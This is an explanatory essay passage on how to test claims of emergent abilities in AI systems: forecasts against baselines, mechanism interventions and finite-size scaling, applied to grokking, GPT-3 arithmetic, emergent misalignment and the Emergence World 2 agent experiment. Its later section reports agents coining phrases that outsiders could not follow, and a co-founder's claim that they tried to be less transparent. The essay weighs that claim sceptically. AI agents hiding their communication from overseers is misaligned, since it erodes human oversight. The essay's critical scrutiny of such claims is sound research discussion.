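Finding out whether anyone could have foreseen the ability requires a different test from these. People write down probabilities before the result is known, and researchers compare those forecasts with a *baseline*, a simple rule such as continuing the recent trend. If the baseline did well and the people did badly, they failed to anticipate something they could have predicted from the available data. If both did badly, the data or the rule may have been inadequate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the network reorganised.

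The record also has to include abilities that never appeared. Suppose people give each of many possible abilities a 5% chance of appearing in the next model, while the baseline gives each 40%. A common penalty is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened:

| | People (5%) | Baseline (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if the ability appears | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| Penalty if it does not appear | 0.05 | 0.51 |

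The people have the better record overall if fewer than about 18% of the abilities appear, although each one that does appear will look like a failure on their part. When perfectly calibrated forecasters give events a 5% chance, about one in 20 of those events still happens, and a list of surprises contains only the ones that did.

### Finding a mechanism and interfering with it

To meet the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, researchers have to find a candidate mechanism inside the network. They can then remove or alter it and check that the ability disappears while other abilities remain. If the ability survives, the candidate was either a by-product or one of several mechanisms that can produce it. As a control, researchers can make the same change to random parts of the network of equal size. If they find no candidate, the network may have no compact mechanism for the ability, or they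 may lack the tools to detect it.

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a small experiment with useful controls. Its author, Zichao Wei (not the Wei of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities), trained a grid of cells to classify strings of symbols as legal or illegal arithmetic expressions. Each cell stands for a pair of positions in the string and repeatedly updates its values from the symbols at those positions and the values of nearby cells. All cells share one rule with 18,658 parameters. Training corrected only the corner cell that gives the output. After training on strings of up to 12 symbols, the network correctly classified strings of 1,000 symbols, as long as the legal ones were flat. It failed on brackets nested two deep until the training data included more of them.

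The cells that training had not corrected settled into an ordered pattern. It correlated at about 0.71 with the chart that CKY, a standard parsing algorithm, fills in to work out which parts of a string belong together. Zichao Wei then trained the same design on two languages so simple that they need no such chart. The grid stayed almost flat, with 130 times less variance on one language and 40 times less on the other, so this design does not produce the pattern on every task. Cells communicate only with nearby cells, so any information about the middle of the string must pass through the grid to reach the corner cell. This does not establish how much of the pattern the network uses, because a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only half the variation.

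Zichao Wei reserves "emergence" for order that arises from local interactions under a shared rule, with all parts updating at once and no outside coordination. He counts attention as global coordination, so language models would fail his standard no matter what researchers found inside them.

### Whether a transition sharpens as the system grows

Strictly speaking, an abrupt phase transition exists only in an infinite system. In a real, finite system, the change spreads over a range of the control variable that narrows as the system grows. *Finite-size scaling* is the study of how this range narrows.

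Mathematicians understand the case of the villages with randomly built roads well. The largest connected group starts to grow rapidly when the average number of roads per village passes 1, but with *N* villages the change is spread over roughly *N*^(−1/3) on either side of that value. The range is about 0.9 to 1.1 for a thousand villages, 0.99 to 1.01 for a million, and 0.999 to 1.001 for a billion.

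To test for such a pattern, researchers measure systems of several sizes and look for a rescaling that puts all the curves on top of one another:

score = *F*((*x* − *x*_c) × *N*^*a*)

Here *x* is the control variable, *x*_c is its critical value, *a* sets how fast the transition sharpens with size, and *F* is one curve shared by all sizes. (For the villages, *a* is 1/3, and the height of the curve also needs rescaling.) The change behaves like a phase transition if one choice of *x*_c and a positive *a* makes the curves for all sizes coincide, but not if the rise stays equally wide as the system grows. With only two or three sizes, many S-shaped curves will overlap after enough adjustment, so the formula should also predict the curve for a size that wasn't used to fit it.

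A test of whether a transition sharpens with size must vary the size of the network, not the length of the exam. Suppose a model answers each exam question correctly with probability *p* and passes if it gets more than half right. As *p* goes from 0.45 to 0.55, the chance of passing rises from 16% to 84% on an exam of 101 questions, and from under 0.1% to over 99.9% on one of 1,001. The transition sharpens as the exam gets longer, even though the questions don't affect one another. With exact-match scoring, by contrast, under the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, longer answers move the rise towards larger models but leave its steepness unchanged on a logarithmic size axis.

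The usual graph of emergent abilities can't show whether a transition sharpens as networks grow, because model size is already its horizontal axis. Researchers would need to vary something else, such as the share of arithmetic in the training data, in networks of several sizes. Krakauer and colleagues add that scale is a poor counterpart to temperature because it covers a vast number of interdependent weights or tokens rather than a single quantity.

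Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats apparent jumps, transformer mechanisms and finite-size scaling under separate headings. The separation is justified because the three behave differently under the tests. A metric artefact disappears under a better metric, while a finite-size transition remains and sharpens as the network grows. The formation of a mechanism also remains, and researchers can locate the parts responsible, but it need not sharpen with size. For example, induction heads form early in training in models of many sizes, which is a real change in each model whether or not it is a phase transition.

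### Agents that coined their own phrases

People often report an emergent behaviour before anyone has run most of these tests. In September 2026 the New York company Emergence AI published Emergence World 2, an experiment with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on their own. The agents shared simulated worlds, where they used tools, managed resources and voted on decisions. They coined phrases that outsiders could not follow, although nobody had told them to invent vocabulary.

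The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the company's full report, describes eight worlds that each began with ten agents and mostly ran for 16 days. Seven used models from a single developer, and the eighth used a mixture. An agent running on an Anthropic model wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers, so the phrase apparently described a paper that became more accurate with each of three reviews.

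According to The Insider, 40% of messages in the Gemini world were unintelligible, compared with 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. Other language models judged the messages, under instructions to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. The figures therefore do not show how many messages people failed to understand, although a headline such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) gives that impression.

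La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* gives higher figures for the same three worlds, about 55%, 50% and over 40%, reached within the first days. If both sets of figures use the same measure, messages at other times must have been clearer. That fits badly with the claim in ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* that the conversations became less intelligible as they went on.

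A shared phrase can also be clear. Agents in the Mistral world repeated "ledger remembers who", a reminder that everyone's past actions stay on record, almost 5,000 times. Yet La Nación reports that the share of unclear messages in that world was nearly always below 5%.

The experiment ran each of its eight conditions once, in a single world. Ten agents who talk to one another can't be counted as independent cases, and the gap between Gemini and Claude could come from chance events in two worlds. The Grok world died out on the fourth day, and a single run can't show whether that is typical. Emergence AI remarks on its *EMERGENCE WORLD* page that long-term coordination tends either to lock in or to fail outright, which is a good reason to expect large differences between runs. The company's earlier study, described in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, May 2026), also ran only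 one world per model, comparing five worlds that were otherwise the same.

These accounts describe comparisons between models but don't mention a separate baseline, such as agents working alone or human messages judged by the same instruction. Notes between hospital doctors, for example, might also look unintelligible to a technically trained outsider.

The reason for the phrases is unknown. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria' incompreensível* (2026) reports that Satya Nitta, the company's co-founder, told *Science* he did not know exactly why the agents communicated this way, but saw "clear evidence" that they were trying to be less transparent than expected. The article notes that the study has not been peer reviewed. According to The Insider, however, the study cautions that shared jargon alone is not evidence of deliberate concealment. The linguist Niall Curry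 suggested to reporters that the agents may be making communication more efficient and saving computing power. The agents may also be imitating their training text, which is full of groups that develop slang.

According to Exame, Facebook's negotiating chatbots slipped into a compressed, repetitive English in 2017. Some drift was foreseeable, but it is less clear whether anyone could have predicted how far and how fast the language would change. The coverage mentions no forecasts from before the experiment.

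Every world began with ten agents, so the experiment can't show whether the effect depends on group size. In August 2026, researchers at City St George's, University of London, and two other universities argued that new norms can appear as groups of agents grow. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication evolves in populations of agents. It may be suitable for comparing groups of different sizes.

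### Four cases side by side

| Test | Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Grokking of addition modulo 113 | Emergent misalignment | Phrases in Emergence World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the metric | A smooth rise in the chance of each right token can explain the scores | The jump remains in the loss | An internal feature changes before the answers do | No human ratings reported |
| More scales and test items | Extra problems in similar arithmetic show slight ability in small models; no sizes between 13 and 175 billion | Measurements throughout training show a gradual build-up | 20% on eight selected questions, 6% on 48 fixed ones | Not run: one group size |
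| Many seeds | Not run on GPT-3; small addition models split into clusters | Many small networks do it, with delays that depend on the settings | Two runs per open model, with mixed results | Not run: one world per condition |
| Elicit it earlier | Smaller models already add a little | The rotation method is in place before the jump | Adding a few directions to an untouched model produces it | None reported |
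| Forecasts against a baseline | None recorded; a curve fitted afterwards gives 72%, against 80% | No general method gives the timing | A survey found surprise, without probabilities or a baseline | None reported |
| Find a mechanism and intervene | Not run on GPT-3 | Removing five frequencies reduces performance to chance | Removing a few directions during fine-tuning prevents it | None reported |
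| Sharpening with size | Not run; needs another control variable | Not run by Nanda and colleagues | Not run by Schreiber and Goldstein | Not run: every world began with ten agents |

Grokking has the fullest column partly because the network is small enough to retrain and analyse in detail. GPT-3's column has gaps partly because outsiders can't inspect its weights. A missing result often means that a test was too expensive or that researchers lacked access, so it isn't evidence against the claim.

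The agents' phrases would be fairly easy to test further. Emergence AI could run five copies of one world with the same model, and give the same tasks to agents that work alone. If the share of unclear messages varied as much between copies as it did between Gemini and Claude, there would be no reason to attribute the difference to the models. If the notes of the agents working alone became just as obscure, we would not need a society of agents to explain the obscurity.
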